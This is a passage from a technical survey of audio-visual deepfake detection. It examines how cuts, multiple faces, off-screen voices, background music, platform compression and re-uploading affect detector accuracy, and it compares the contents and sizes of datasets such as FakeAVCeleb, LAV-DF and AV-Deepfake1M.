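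Errors can continue after a cut if the tracking software treats the faces before and after it as one person. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes a system that runs 19 published detectors. It reports that weak face detection and tracking often led to missed faces and wrong identities, which made deepfake detection significantly worse. The paper gives no separate figure for cuts.

The usual remedy is to find the cuts first and track each face only within its own shot, as in *VoxCeleb* (2017), a collection of celebrity speech. Windows taken from within a track can't mix two people. But a shot shorter than the window, here one second, gets no score, and fast-edited videos have many such shots.

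There seem to be no published controlled experiments on cuts. A researcher could easily run one by joining single-shot clips that have the same label and comparing the detector's scores before and after. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from the way windows work, the tracking failures and TrueMedia.org's warning that quick cuts could cause its detectors to flag a video as suspicious. This evidence supports removing windows that span a cut, but it can't show how much accuracy detectors lose on a typical edited video.

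### More than one face

Pu, Mangaokar and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Videos in the Wild*, counted faces in 1,869 fakes found on YouTube and Bilibili in early 2020. They ran a face detector on frames from each video and used the highest count in any one frame. Nearly 26% of the posted fakes had more than one face, compared with between 0% and 8% in six laboratory datasets.

This count is easy to repeat on any corpus, but a poster on the wall or a passer-by can raise it, and an interview that cuts between two people, each alone in the shot, still counts as a single-face video. Comparing faces across the whole clip to count distinct people would fix the second problem. The 26% also comes from a sample of old face swaps made mostly for entertainment, so it is a poor guide to the clips people post now.

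A video with several faces is harder to check because only one of them may have been altered. Pu and colleagues found posted videos with one fake face among several real ones, and others in which most frames were unaltered. A detector that processes only the largest face may examine the wrong person, but examining every face creates more chances for a false alarm, particularly on people in the background. *MINTIME* (2022) points out that detectors usually resize every face to the same dimensions, which discards information about how large each face was in the scene. Enlarging a background face blurs it, and a detector may mistake that blur for a trace of forgery.

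Hu, Fan and Sim (2025), in *Seeing Through Deepfakes*, report that most detectors struggle when a video has several faces. They studied how people spot the fake in a group and found four clues: whether movement fits the scene, whether the faces look compatible, whether people look at one another naturally, and whether each face suits its body. A detector built around these clues was 5.8% more accurate than earlier methods on datasets it had not trained on. This suggests that cropping a video to a single face removes useful information. The comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy a detector loses when a second face is added, because that would require testing it on the same fake with and without the extra person.

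### Voices that don't belong to the visible face

Counting speakers takes more steps than counting faces. *Spot the conversation* (2020) describes how to do it for a dataset of conversations:

1. Split the video at its cuts, find the faces and track each one through its shot.
2. Mark the parts of the soundtrack that contain speech.
3. Compare the movement of each mouth with the sound to find out who is speaking, a step known as active-speaker detection.
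4. Treat speech that matches no visible mouth as off-screen speech.
5. Turn each stretch of speech into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and compare the off-screen voices with those of the visible speakers.

The last step separates a narrator who never appears from a guest who keeps talking while the camera shows someone else.

The threshold in step 3 strongly affects the result. In a benchmark test for *VoxCeleb*, active-speaker detection had a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.613, so it never picked a wrong face but missed almost four in ten speaking faces. That setting is good for building a clean dataset, but it would give misleading measurements of a corpus because speech from each missed face would count as off-screen.

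The method also fails on some fakes. If someone lays a cloned voice over genuine footage, the lips don't match the audio and the software labels the speaker as off-screen, so counts for the fake half of a dataset are unreliable. A collector who uses the same check to filter clips will discard some of the fakes most needed to train a detector.

FakeAVCeleb's real clips come from *VoxCeleb2*, which was built with this kind of filtering. Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman (2018) searched YouTube for each celebrity's name plus the word "interview" and kept only speech that matched the celebrity's moving lips, a step that can reject dubbing and voice-over. FakeAVCeleb's real clips should therefore contain very little narration by somebody out of shot. They may still resemble social media in their background sound, because VoxCeleb2 includes laughter, music and people talking over one another.

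Off-screen speech is a particular problem for detectors that combine several checks. The detector in *Teacher-Student Structure for Domain Adaptation in Ensemble Audio-Visual Video Deepfake Detection* has one network for the picture, one for the sound and one that compares them. For each short piece of video, it averages only the scores above 0.5. If a narrator is off-screen and the comparison network gives 0.9 while the other two give 0.1, the piece scores 0.9, whereas averaging all three would give 0.37. This rule makes sense for catching a fake with only one altered track, but it also means that one mistaken network can determine the piece's score. The detector then averages the scores of all the pieces, so a few seconds of narration may do no harm, but a video narrated throughout is likely to be flagged.

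Few studies measure how often extra voices cause errors. *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection via Forgery-aware Audio-Visual Adaptation* shows failures on mixed voices but doesn't give a rate. Audio-only tests are also scarce. *Multi-Speaker Conversational Audio Deepfake* (2026), which introduced a dataset of 2,830 real and synthetic conversations, still described detecting such fakes as an unexplored problem.

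### Turning many scores into one

Edited videos and group scenes often mix real and fake material, so the rule for combining a detector's scores can matter as much as the detector. *Sharp Multiple Instance Learning for DeepFake Video Detection* (2020) describes the typical method as sampling frames and taking the average or maximum of their scores.

If a 30-second clip has four fake seconds that score 0.9 and 26 real seconds that score 0.1, its average score is (4 × 0.9 + 26 × 0.1) / 30 ≈ 0.21. With a threshold of 0.5, averaging the scores would label the clip real, while taking the maximum, 0.9, would label it fake.

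Taking the maximum score produces more false alarms as videos get longer. Suppose a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly scoring any one second of genuine video above 0.5, and these errors are independent. It would then flag 26% of genuine 30-second clips. The fakes that Cho and colleagues collected lasted 18 seconds on average on TikTok and just over two minutes on YouTube. For genuine videos of those lengths, the false-alarm rates would be 17% and 71%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true rates would be lower, but they would still rise with length. Laboratory clips often last ten seconds or less, so tests on them miss most of this increase.

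As a compromise, Pu and colleagues took the highest face score in each frame and then averaged only the highest-scoring frames. Averaging the top three seconds of the example clip still gives 0.9. A genuine clip with one stray second at 0.9 gets 0.37 and passes. But so does a fake with only one altered second, so this rule would miss many replaced words. It also makes cuts more important, because if windows that span a cut get high scores, the rule will select them.

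Averaging suits clips that are fake throughout. In the *Teacher-Student Structure* experiments, averaging nine pieces of each video instead of using one raised the AUC on DFDC from 0.60 to 0.69. Averaging scores well on a test set made only of such clips, so a developer who relies on that test set may choose the wrong rule for posted video.

### Which features go with errors on Deepfake-Eval-2024

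Chandra and colleagues looked for features that were more common when detectors made mistakes on Deepfake-Eval-2024. They examined some detectors as published and others after fine-tuning (further training) on 60% of the dataset, and tested on the rest. People checked all the test videos and images, plus 2,000 four-second pieces of audio. The table shows how much lower accuracy was when a feature was present.

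| Feature | Type of detector | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only some faces are fake | Video | 31% | 16.85% |
| Changes outside the face | Video | 17.4% | 35.47% |
| Music in the background | Audio | not reported | 17.94% |
| Background noise | Audio | not reported | 7.66% |
| Silence | Audio | not reported | 35.39% |
| Language other than English | Audio | not reported | 7.21% |
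| Text on the image | Image | not reported | 9% |

The paper doesn't make clear whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. They are also only associations, since videos with one fake face among several may be longer or have smaller faces, and either could explain part of the 31%. The paper doesn't report on cuts.

Both video results fit the usual assumption that a fake video is fake throughout and only in the face. Fine-tuning roughly halved the gap for partly fake videos but doubled it for changes outside the face, such as altered objects or places. The second gap could have grown simply because the detectors improved on other videos while still examining only faces, which more training examples would not fix.

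The drop for text on images was not statistically significant, and text appeared in only about 5% of the images that detectors misclassified. This finding also concerns still images, so it adds little to the DeepFake-MIX results.

The large figure for silence is partly due to how the audio is labelled. The labelling rules count audio without speech as real unless there is other evidence of AI. But the audio test cuts recordings into four-second pieces, and if each piece inherits the label of its recording, a silent pause in a fake speech counts as fake even though it contains no voice to examine. Tests of voice detectors should leave out silent pieces or score them separately.

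Music is more worrying, because people often add it to deepfakes. The detectors' rate of missed fakes was 26.12% higher when music was present. Still, only about a third of the audio errors involved music, so most had some other cause.

### Music and other background sound

A sound classifier can label each second of a soundtrack as speech, music, traffic, applause and so on. The share of speech with music behind it is a good first measure, but how loud the music is relative to the speech also matters. Software can separate the voice from everything else, which allows an estimate of the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), defined as 10 × log₁₀(speech power / background power). At 5 dB the speech has about three times the power of the music, and at 40 dB it has 10,000 times the power, so the music is barely audible.

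Experiments that add music to clean speech have produced conflicting results. Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, tested ten detectors with music at 5 to 40 dB. Most performed well at every level, and only three, RawNet2, CLAP and Wave2Vec2, got noticeably worse as the music grew louder. However, all the fakes came from one dataset, WaveFake, and imitated recordings of a single reader. Most of the detectors were almost perfect on the clean version, so they could lose some evidence and still answer correctly. In contrast, *DeePen* (2025) reports that background music reduced the accuracy of each of six detectors by more than a third on another speech dataset.

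Music may harm detection partly because it fills the pauses in speech. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026), masking the silences made one detector, AASIST, accept 99.99% of fakes as genuine, while another was almost unaffected. Yet AASIST was among the detectors that coped with music in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The cues a detector relies on may therefore depend on its training data, so a result for one copy of a detector may not hold for a copy trained on different data.

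Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, trained four detectors on speech mixed with environmental sounds. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings wrongly flagged. It was between about 3% and 10% for fake speech from sources in the training data, whether the accompanying sound was real or synthetic. It was between 37% and 50% for a podcast-style speech generator that was new to the detectors, with real background sound. An unfamiliar generator was therefore a much bigger problem than the background. The experiment didn't include music or detectors trained only on clean speech, so it doesn't contradict the losses on posted clips.

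Removing background sound before running the detector can create new errors. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MixedTruth*, warn that separating a voice from its background leaves artefacts that make detection less accurate. In *AUDDT* (2025), a detector classified 82% of genuine recordings as fake after enhancement software had cleaned them. Li and colleagues found that enhancement helped on their corrupted audio, so the benefit depends on the detector and the recording. The *AUDDT* result also matters when posts aren't processed before detection, because many creators clean up their own speech before uploading. A dataset whose real clips all have unprocessed sound can't be used to measure how often a detector wrongly flags their posts.

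Labels also need to cover speech and background sound separately. *MADBench* (2026) pairs genuine video with speech and background sound that can each be real or manipulated. Manipulated background sound made fake speech harder to detect, but fake speech didn't make manipulated background sound harder to detect. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, synthetic background sound made recordings from the unfamiliar speech generator easier to flag as fake. The results are compatible because a recording in that experiment counted as fake if either part was synthetic, so a detector could classify it correctly from the background sound while missing the fake speech.

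Zheng and colleagues label whether speech and background sound are each present and whether each is real or synthetic, which gives eight combinations. Posted video needs this distinction because genuine speech over AI-generated music would count as fake if the whole soundtrack had a single label. A detector trained on that label could learn to flag real speakers because of their background music.

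## Checking for compression and re-uploading

The person editing a video adds captions, cuts and music. After the upload, the platform usually decodes the file and compresses it again, which is called transcoding. A dataset with plenty of captions and music may still be unlike social media if its clips were never transcoded.

### What happens to an upload

Platforms often reduce the resolution of videos. Marcon, Pasquini and Boato (2021) uploaded clips to Facebook and YouTube and downloaded them again in *Detection of Manipulated Face Videos over Social Networks*. On average, the copies had 0.8 times the original resolution on Facebook and 0.64 times on YouTube. Reducing the resolution merges neighbouring pixels, so patterns finer than the new pixels disappear.

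The platform may also change the frame rate. Video at 25 frames per second can't show movement faster than 12.5 cycles per second, so converting from 30 frames per second removes some of the fastest jitter around a mouth. In *LADDER*, Chen and Xu (2026) built a detector that relies only on lip movement. Converting clips to 25 frames per second lowered its average AUC by about 0.05.

Next, a codec compresses the picture. H.264, one of the most common, splits each frame into blocks, predicts each block from its neighbours or from another frame, and stores only the difference. It describes that difference as a mix of coarse and fine patterns and rounds their strengths. The finest patterns are usually weak, so many of them round to zero.

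The constant rate factor, or CRF, sets how much the encoder rounds. In the usual H.264 software it runs from 0 to 51, and a higher number means a smaller file and a worse picture. As a rule of thumb, raising the CRF by six halves the bitrate, so going from CRF 23 to CRF 40 leaves about a seventh of the data.

A separate codec, such as AAC or Opus, compresses the soundtrack. It keeps the detail people are likely to hear and discards much of the rest, often including the highest frequencies. If somebody downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere, compression starts again from a copy that has already lost detail.

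### Measuring compression in bits per pixel

Bitrates alone are hard to compare because a large picture needs more data than a small one. Dividing by the number of pixels per second corrects for this:

bits per pixel = bitrate / (width × height × frames per second)

Suppose a phone records 1080p video at 30 frames per second and 8 Mbit/s, and a platform converts it to 720p at 1.5 Mbit/s. These bitrates are illustrative.

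- Original: 8,000,000 / (1920 × 1080 × 30) ≈ 0.13 bits per pixel
- Copy: 1,500,000 / (1280 × 720 × 30) ≈ 0.05 bits per pixel

The face loses even more than these figures suggest, because it also gets smaller. A face 300 pixels wide and high in the original is 200 by 200 in the copy. If the encoder spread its bits evenly, the face would get about 11,600 bits per frame before the upload and 2,200 after it, less than a fifth as many.

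Free software such as ffprobe lists the resolution, frame rate, codec and bitrate of every clip in a folder. Anyone assessing a dataset can run it on the dataset's clips and on a few hundred posts from the target platform, then compare the two distributions. Bitrate comparisons work best within one codec, since newer codecs such as VP9 need fewer bits than H.264 for the same quality. Content also affects bitrate, since footage of a still newsreader needs fewer bits than footage of a dancer.

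Bits per pixel also describes only the last compression. If someone saves a badly degraded clip again at a high bitrate, the figure goes up but the lost detail doesn't come back. A reposted clip can therefore have a high figure despite poor image quality, so a person should also look at some of the frames.

### Which traces survive

Compression mostly removes fine traces, such as slightly too smooth skin texture or the regular high-frequency patterns that some generators leave. It can also add misleading ones. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) points out that JPEG compression of still images leaves edges between its 8 × 8 blocks that detectors can mistake for forgery. Platforms also leave their own traces, which can reveal where someone shared a file, according to *Deepfake Media Forensics* (2024).

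Lip timing and larger movements should survive compression better because they don't depend on single pixels. The LipSyncTIMIT dataset allows a direct test because it includes each clip in its original form and at CRF 23 and CRF 40. Datta, Jia and Lyu (2025), in *Detecting Lip-Syncing Deepfakes*, took recordings of 43 volunteers reading short sentences and redrew the mouths with five generators, using the original audio, other real speech or synthetic speech. The dataset's total of 9,090 fakes counts all three versions of each clip, so there are 3,030 different fakes, made from 202 real videos.

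The table combines their AUC results with those of Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVe*.

| Detector | What it examines | Original | CRF 23 | CRF 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | Face in single frames | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| FaceBlend | Traces of blending on the face | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| LIPINC-V2 | Appearance of the mouth over time | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| AVAD | Match between lips and sound | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
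| AVSync | Match between lips and sound | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Compression at CRF 23 does little damage, but at CRF 40 the two detectors that look for flaws in the face are close to guessing. The most informative comparison is between FaceBlend and AVSync, because Shahzad and colleagues trained both on the same real videos from LipSyncTIMIT. AVSync, which compares lips with sound, kept almost all of its performance, while FaceBlend, which looks for signs of blending, fell close to guessing.

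AVSync's score of 0.98 probably overstates how well lip timing survives on other videos. The detector had seen real clips from this dataset, and Chen and Xu found that all the real clips run at 30 frames per second, while two of the five generators produce 25. A detector might exploit that difference, which compression doesn't remove. AVSync also did worse on FakeAVCeleb. Its AUC there was 0.85 after training on the original LipSyncTIMIT clips and 0.66 after training on the CRF 40 copies, so training on heavily compressed clips can evidently make a detector worse on other datasets.

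Shahzad and colleagues' full system averages AVSync's output with that of three detectors that examine only the picture. At CRF 40, the full system had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.98 for AVSync alone, because the other three detectors were no better than guessing.

Platforms probably compress most clips less heavily than CRF 40, so tests at intermediate levels are more useful. Chen and Xu tested several of these levels on LipSyncTIMIT, along with other kinds of damage. Their detector, LADDER, tracks 64 points around the lips and doesn't use pixels or sound in its decision. The figures are AUCs.

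| Condition | Xception | LIPINC-V2 | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRF 23 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| CRF 28 | 0.82 | not tested | 0.91 |
| CRF 32 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| CRF 36 | 0.73 | not tested | 0.83 |
| CRF 40 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Picture shrunk fourfold | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Strong blur | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Strong noise | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

LADDER isn't the best detector on high-quality copies, but it holds up better than others under compression up to CRF 32. Lip movement becomes harder to detect under heavier compression. At CRF 40, LADDER's AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, on fakes from one generator, IP-LAP.

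A person's identity and typical gestures should also survive compression fairly well, since they are visible even in a small picture, but none of these experiments tested a detector that relies on them.

Chen and Xu's results also give a first idea of how reposting affects detection. Compressing the CRF 23 clips again at CRF 23 lowered Xception's AUC from 0.883 to 0.862 and LADDER's from 0.917 to 0.915. Clips compressed at CRF 23 and then at CRF 40 gave almost the same results as the dataset's own CRF 40 copies. The strongest compression seems to matter more than the number of compressions, although a real repost may also resize or crop the picture.

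As in the DeepSpeak comparison, AUC doesn't show the whole problem. Chen and Xu set LADDER's threshold so that it would flag 1% of real clips like those in its training data. It then flagged 15% of the real LipSyncTIMIT clips at CRF 23 and 26% at CRF 40. Resetting the threshold with 20 real LipSyncTIMIT clips brought false alarms down to about 1%, but the detector then missed most of the harder fakes. When the threshold was reset with 50 clips, it caught only 2% of the IP-LAP fakes at CRF 23, even though its AUC on them was 0.79. A test on compressed video should therefore report recall at a fixed threshold as well as AUC.

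### Uploading the same clips to real platforms

CRF tests reproduce only one part of what a platform does to a video. Marcon and colleagues tested the whole process by putting 280 real FaceForensics++ videos, and five manipulated versions of each, through both Facebook and YouTube. This took 3,360 uploads, most of them semi-manual, and YouTube allowed only 15 a day.

In one study, researchers trained three image networks on clips that had never been uploaded, with a separate detector for each of five types of manipulation. Before the test clips were uploaded, the detectors classified over 96% of frames correctly for four of the types. Accuracy was at most 92% for the fifth, NeuralTextures, which transfers facial movements from another video. Uploading the clips lowered accuracy for every type, though only slightly for one of the face swaps.

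Fine-tuning on uploaded clips raised accuracy by up to 20%. It brought every result above 90% except on NeuralTextures, where accuracy stayed between 78% and 86%. So fine-tuning can only teach a detector to use the traces that remain after upload. For NeuralTextures and one of the face swaps, it also made the detectors worse on clips that had not been uploaded. A detector that has to handle both kinds of clip should therefore also be trained on some original clips.

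*Bridging the Gap* (Montibeller, Shullani et al., 2025) reused the 2021 uploads and added new ones made to Facebook, YouTube and BlueSky in 2025. Results on the new uploads were similar overall. On the 2021 Facebook copies, detectors trained only on unshared clips recognised real videos about as well as fine-tuned detectors did, but missed many more fakes because of compression. With a fixed threshold, false alarms would therefore barely increase, so a platform could not rely on them to tell that its detector was missing more fakes.

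Both studies used face manipulations from an older dataset and detectors that ignore sound, and neither uploaded a clip more than once. They are good evidence that a single upload harms detectors that examine the face frame by frame. It is still unclear how much an upload harms a detector that compares lips with speech.

### What happens to the sound

Speech generators usually end with a vocoder, a program that turns a description of the sound into a waveform. The vocoder leaves small irregularities that many voice detectors rely on, and audio codecs can smooth these away. In *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025), every model tested performed worse on audio compressed with the Opus codec. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios* that three detectors performed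 significantly worse when codecs were combined with lost data packets.

*RTCFake* (Xue, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sent the same real and synthetic speech through seven call and messaging services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. A detector trained on the original files had an equal error rate of 5.4% on originals and an average of 13.8% after transmission, ranging from 6.8% to 20.4% by service. Adding transmitted speech to the training data lowered that average to 8.6%.

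The researchers also compared the features that a neural network extracts from speech before and after transmission. Features of single short frames changed a lot, while averages over whole speech sounds, such as vowels, were more stable. Training the detector to keep those averages constant lowered the error rate to 6.8%. As with video, larger patterns survived better than fine ones. But live calls also suppress noise and lose packets, so these figures can't be applied directly to posted clips.

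Fake Speech Wild consists of clips posted to online platforms. Xie and colleagues trained their best detector on three public laboratory datasets, one of which included MP3 and other common formats. The detector's equal error rate was below 1% on held-back clips from those datasets but 17.2% on Fake Speech Wild. The rate was 11.5% on YouTube, 12.9% on Bilibili, 15.3% on Ximalaya and 23.1% on Douyin.

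The researchers then tried to prepare the detector for social media by adding artificial noise, music, echoes and distortion to the laboratory speech. On In-the-Wild, an older collection of English speech from online platforms, this cut the error rate from 9.6% to as little as 2.4%. On Fake Speech Wild, all seven versions of the method raised the error rate, to between 18.8% and 27.4%.

Training on a small amount of posted speech helped more. Adding the 19,962 training pieces of Fake Speech Wild lowered the error rate from 17.2% to 12.6%, and also adding background noise, music and echoes to the laboratory speech lowered it to 11.6%. But all the improvement came from Douyin and Ximalaya. On YouTube and Bilibili, the final detector did slightly worse than the one trained without posted speech.

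Xie and colleagues suggest that the detector learned from the posted speech how each platform encodes sound. That may be part of the reason, but the platforms also differ in their speakers, generators and subjects, and the new training data introduced all of these differences along with the encoding. Isolating the effect of encoding would require an experiment like Xue and colleagues', with the same recordings uploaded to each platform.

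### AV-Deepfake1M++

*AV-Deepfake1M++* (Cai, Chuchra and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to build this kind of damage into an audio-visual dataset. It extends AV-Deepfake1M to 2,051,154 clips, of which 627,936 are real and 1,423,218 are fake. The clips total 4,656 hours and show 7,109 people. The real footage comes from VoxCeleb2, the TED talks in LRS3, and EngageNet, which adds more natural conversation.

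Most fakes change only a few words. A language model reverses the transcript's meaning by replacing, inserting or deleting words. Software separates the speech from the background noise, and a voice-cloning system produces the new words at matching loudness. Where a word is deleted, only the background noise remains. A lip-sync generator then redraws the mouth for the changed segment. The dataset includes all four combinations of real and fake video and audio.

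Cai and colleagues describe seven generators, four for speech (VITS, YourTTS, F5TTS and XTTSv2) and three for lip-sync (TalkLip, LatentSync and Diff2Lip), but their introduction gives a total of nine.

After the fakes were made, clips were damaged with 36 kinds of perturbation. The training and validation sets use 15 for video and 12 for audio (11 according to the paper's introduction). The video perturbations include blur, noise, camera shake, lens distortion and poor exposure, and the audio ones include echo, clipping, hiss and changes of speed. The two test sets use nine others, such as missing or shuffled frames and stuttering sound.

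Each clip can have no perturbations, one or several. Cai and colleagues don't report perturbation rates separately for real and fake clips. Users of the dataset should calculate these rates, because a difference could reveal whether a clip is real or fake.

The baseline detectors did badly. Xception had an AUC of 0.55 on the larger test set and 0.57 on the smaller one. BA-TFD+, which tries to find the altered segment, had an average precision of 14% when a segment counted as found if its overlap with the true one was at least half of their combined span. It had reached 96% on the older LAV-DF dataset. The strongest teams in a public challenge did much better on the larger test set, with an AUC of 0.98 for classifying clips and an average precision of 78% for finding segments.

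Cai and colleagues attribute the large drop in BA-TFD+'s performance to the new perturbations and generators. The results can't show how much the perturbations contributed, because the test sets also contain different people and sources of real footage. Running the detectors on the same test clips with and without the perturbations would show how much they matter.

### Random damage and a platform's fixed process

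AV-Deepfake1M++ only roughly imitates the effects of uploading. Just one of the 15 training perturbations for video is meant to resemble compression, and it shrinks and enlarges the picture instead of running a codec. Many of the others imitate a bad camera. Platforms process the whole of each upload in a set order, but a clip in this dataset may have no damage or a mixture that no platform would produce.

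Several of the perturbations have the opposite effect to a codec. Noise, for example, adds fine detail, whereas compression removes it. Chen and Xu's results show that detectors react differently to the two. LADDER's AUC was 0.89 at CRF 32 but 0.62 under strong noise. A developer who chose a detector by its score on noisy clips might reject one that works well on uploads.

Randomly degrading training files can still be useful because it stops a detector from relying on details found only in clean files. In the Fake Speech Wild experiments, this helped once the training data included speech posted on social media, but not when it was used in place of that speech.

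Simulating the whole sharing process is closer to real uploading than adding isolated kinds of damage. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on AI-generated clips with and without a simulation of how videos spread on social media. Five versions of fine-tuned detectors caught an average of 46.0% of fakes without the simulation and 1.4% under the full simulation. The clips show wars, disasters and other crises, so the drop may be a different size for fakes of a person talking.

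Montibeller and colleagues measured a platform's settings instead of guessing them. Their method has four steps:

1. Upload at least 30 clips of each resolution and download the copies.
2. Read each copy's new resolution, frame rate and bitrate.
3. Compress the original at that resolution, raising the CRF one step at a time until its bitrate is no higher than the copy's.
4. Average the CRF values for each output resolution and apply them to the rest of the dataset.

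Detectors fine-tuned on these imitation uploads did about as well in most tests as those fine-tuned on real ones. The main exception was NeuralTextures on YouTube, where detectors fine-tuned on imitations caught fewer fakes. Imitating uploads for a dataset of thousands of clips takes a few dozen real uploads per resolution instead of thousands.

The averaging in the last step makes the imitations too uniform. Platforms resize consistently, but the CRF varies a lot with a clip's texture and length. Drawing each clip's CRF at random from the measured values would restore some of that variety. The method also covers only the picture, so anyone preparing audio-visual clips would have to measure the platform's audio codec and bitrate too. Imitating a repost would require running the whole process twice.

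## Comparing how many samples FakeAVCeleb, LAV-DF, AV-Deepfake1M and DeepSpeak hold

FakeAVCeleb, LAV-DF, AV-Deepfake1M and DeepSpeak are laboratory datasets of people talking. They range from 20,000 clips to more than a million, but a larger dataset isn't necessarily more varied, because researchers can make many clips from the same footage. The table compares their contents and shows which features of social media video they include.

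| | FakeAVCeleb | LAV-DF | AV-Deepfake1M | DeepSpeak (1.1 and 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First released | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Real footage | VoxCeleb2 | VoxCeleb2 | VoxCeleb2 | New webcam recordings |
| Real clips | 500 | 36,431 | 286,721 | 16,043 |
| Fake clips | 19,500 | 99,873 | 860,039 | 14,005 |
| Hours | About 43 (estimate) | Under 495 (estimate) | 1,886 | 100.7 |
| People | 500 | 153 | 2,068 | 500 |
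| Language | English | English | English in the published examples | English |
| Generators | 3 video, 1 voice | 1 video, 1 voice | 1 video, 2 voice | 10 video, 3 voice |
| Consent | No | No | No | Yes |
| Overlays | None added | None added | None added | None added |
| Cuts between shots | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| Several speakers | One main face, but other voices possible | One main face, but other voices possible | One main face, but other voices possible | No |
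| Platform compression | Before faking only | Before faking only | Before faking only | No |

The estimate for FakeAVCeleb assumes that the fakes are as long as the real clips, which last 7.8 seconds on average. The LAV-DF figure is an upper limit. No LAV-DF clip is longer than 20 seconds, and 69.61% are shorter than 10 seconds.

Three of the datasets take their real footage from YouTube, which had already compressed it. The researchers made the fakes afterwards and didn't upload them, so the fakes still contain the generators' fine traces, which a detector can learn to depend on.

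### FakeAVCeleb: whole-clip fakes of 500 celebrities

Khalid and colleagues chose one VoxCeleb2 clip for each of 500 celebrities, with 50 men and 50 women from each of five groups (Black, South Asian, East Asian, white American and white European).

To make its face swaps, FakeAVCeleb used a face-recognition service to find the five most similar faces for each person among people of the same sex and ethnic group. It then swapped faces with two programs, Faceswap and FSGAN. Faceswap trains a new model for each pair of people, for at least 80,000 rounds. One network learns to describe both faces, and two others learn to redraw one face each. FSGAN is quicker. It matches the pose and expression of the two faces, then fills in missing parts and blends the new face into the video.

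SV2TTS clones the voices with three networks. The first summarises a voice from a few seconds of speech. The second uses that summary and a transcript to produce a chart of sound frequencies over time, and the third turns the chart into audio. Another generator, Wav2Lip, redraws the mouth to match a soundtrack.

These tools produced an average of 39 fakes from each real clip:

- one with a cloned voice over the original footage (500 in total)
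- 18 with a fake picture and real sound (9,000)
- 20 with a fake picture and a cloned voice (10,000).

*AVFF* (2024), a paper about a detector, further divides the fakes into seven types. One has only a cloned voice, and the other six combine Faceswap, FSGAN or Wav2Lip with real or cloned sound. Separate scores for each type are useful because a detector could fail on the 500 voice-only fakes, which make up less than 3% of the total, and still have a high average score.

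Each label applies to a whole clip and marks whether the picture and the sound are fake. Khalid and colleagues couldn't watch every fake, so they inspected a sample of each type. Faceswap had produced several defective videos, partly because it is sensitive to lighting. Some bad fakes may remain in the dataset.

FakeAVCeleb has no captions or cuts. It also has no people wearing glasses or hats, so it can't show whether a detector wrongly flags them. Its clips are less than half the average length of the TikTok fakes that Cho and colleagues collected.

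### Why some papers count 570 real and 25,000 fake clips

Papers report different sizes for FakeAVCeleb. Khalid and colleagues give 500 real and 19,500 fake clips, and *AVFF* and *Next-Frame Feature Prediction for Multimodal Deepfake Detection and Temporal Localization* (2025) repeat those numbers. But *Do You Really Mean That?* (Cai, Stefanov and colleagues, 2022), which introduced LAV-DF, lists 570 real clips and more than 25,000 fakes, from over 600 people. The papers on AV-Deepfake1M and DeepSpeak also give 570 and 25,000.

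The larger numbers probably come from an early description of the dataset. Khalid, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of an Audio-Video Multimodal Deepfake Dataset using Unimodal and Multimodal Detectors*, tested FakeAVCeleb before its public release. Their paper gives 490 source videos in one place and 600 in another, although five groups of 100 celebrities would make 500. It also lists the generator DeepFaceLab, which isn't among the four in the final dataset. The AV-Deepfake1M paper cites a preprint of FakeAVCeleb with three authors, while the published version has four. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the AV-Deepfake1M paper's numbers are from an early draft.

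The figures to use for FakeAVCeleb are 500 real videos and 19,500 fakes. The published paper reports results on version 1.2, the version on the official download page. That page gives no file counts, and the number of fakes in the download may differ slightly. *AV-Lip-Sync+* (2023) puts the number of fakes at more than 20,000, and Khalid and colleagues mention "around 20,000" when describing how they made them. Counting the files in a downloaded copy would give an exact number.

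The discrepancy barely changes the share of fake clips in the dataset, which is 97.5% with the published numbers and 97.8% with the larger ones.

### LAV-DF and AV-Deepfake1M: changing a few words

Cai and colleagues built LAV-DF to train detectors that find the altered moment in an otherwise real clip. A forger can reverse what somebody said by changing one word, and they give the example of "Vaccinations are safe" becoming "Vaccinations are dangerous".

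LAV-DF chooses the word automatically. Speech-recognition software transcribes the clip, and a program tries replacing words with their antonyms. Another program gives each version a sentiment score S, which measures how positive or negative the text is. If D is the original transcript and D′ the altered one, the program picks the replacement with the largest value of

|S(D) − S(D′)|.

Clips shorter than ten seconds get at most one replacement, and longer ones get at most two. SV2TTS then generates the new word in the speaker's voice, software matches its loudness to the surrounding speech, and Wav2Lip redraws the mouth.

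Choosing words by rule made the fakes in LAV-DF repetitive. In the later AV-Deepfake1M paper, Cai and colleagues report that a few words in LAV-DF each have a frequency above 10%. For AV-Deepfake1M, they asked ChatGPT to reverse the meaning of each transcript, which gave more than 27 times as many different new words as LAV-DF. A clip of t seconds gets t/10 changes, rounded up, so a seven-second clip gets one change and a 24-second clip gets three.

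ChatGPT can choose between three operations:

- **Replace:** "the great songbook" becomes "the terrible songbook". The software generates the word "terrible" and fits the mouth to it.
- **Insert:** "and unique" becomes "and not unique". The extra word needs new sound and new frames.
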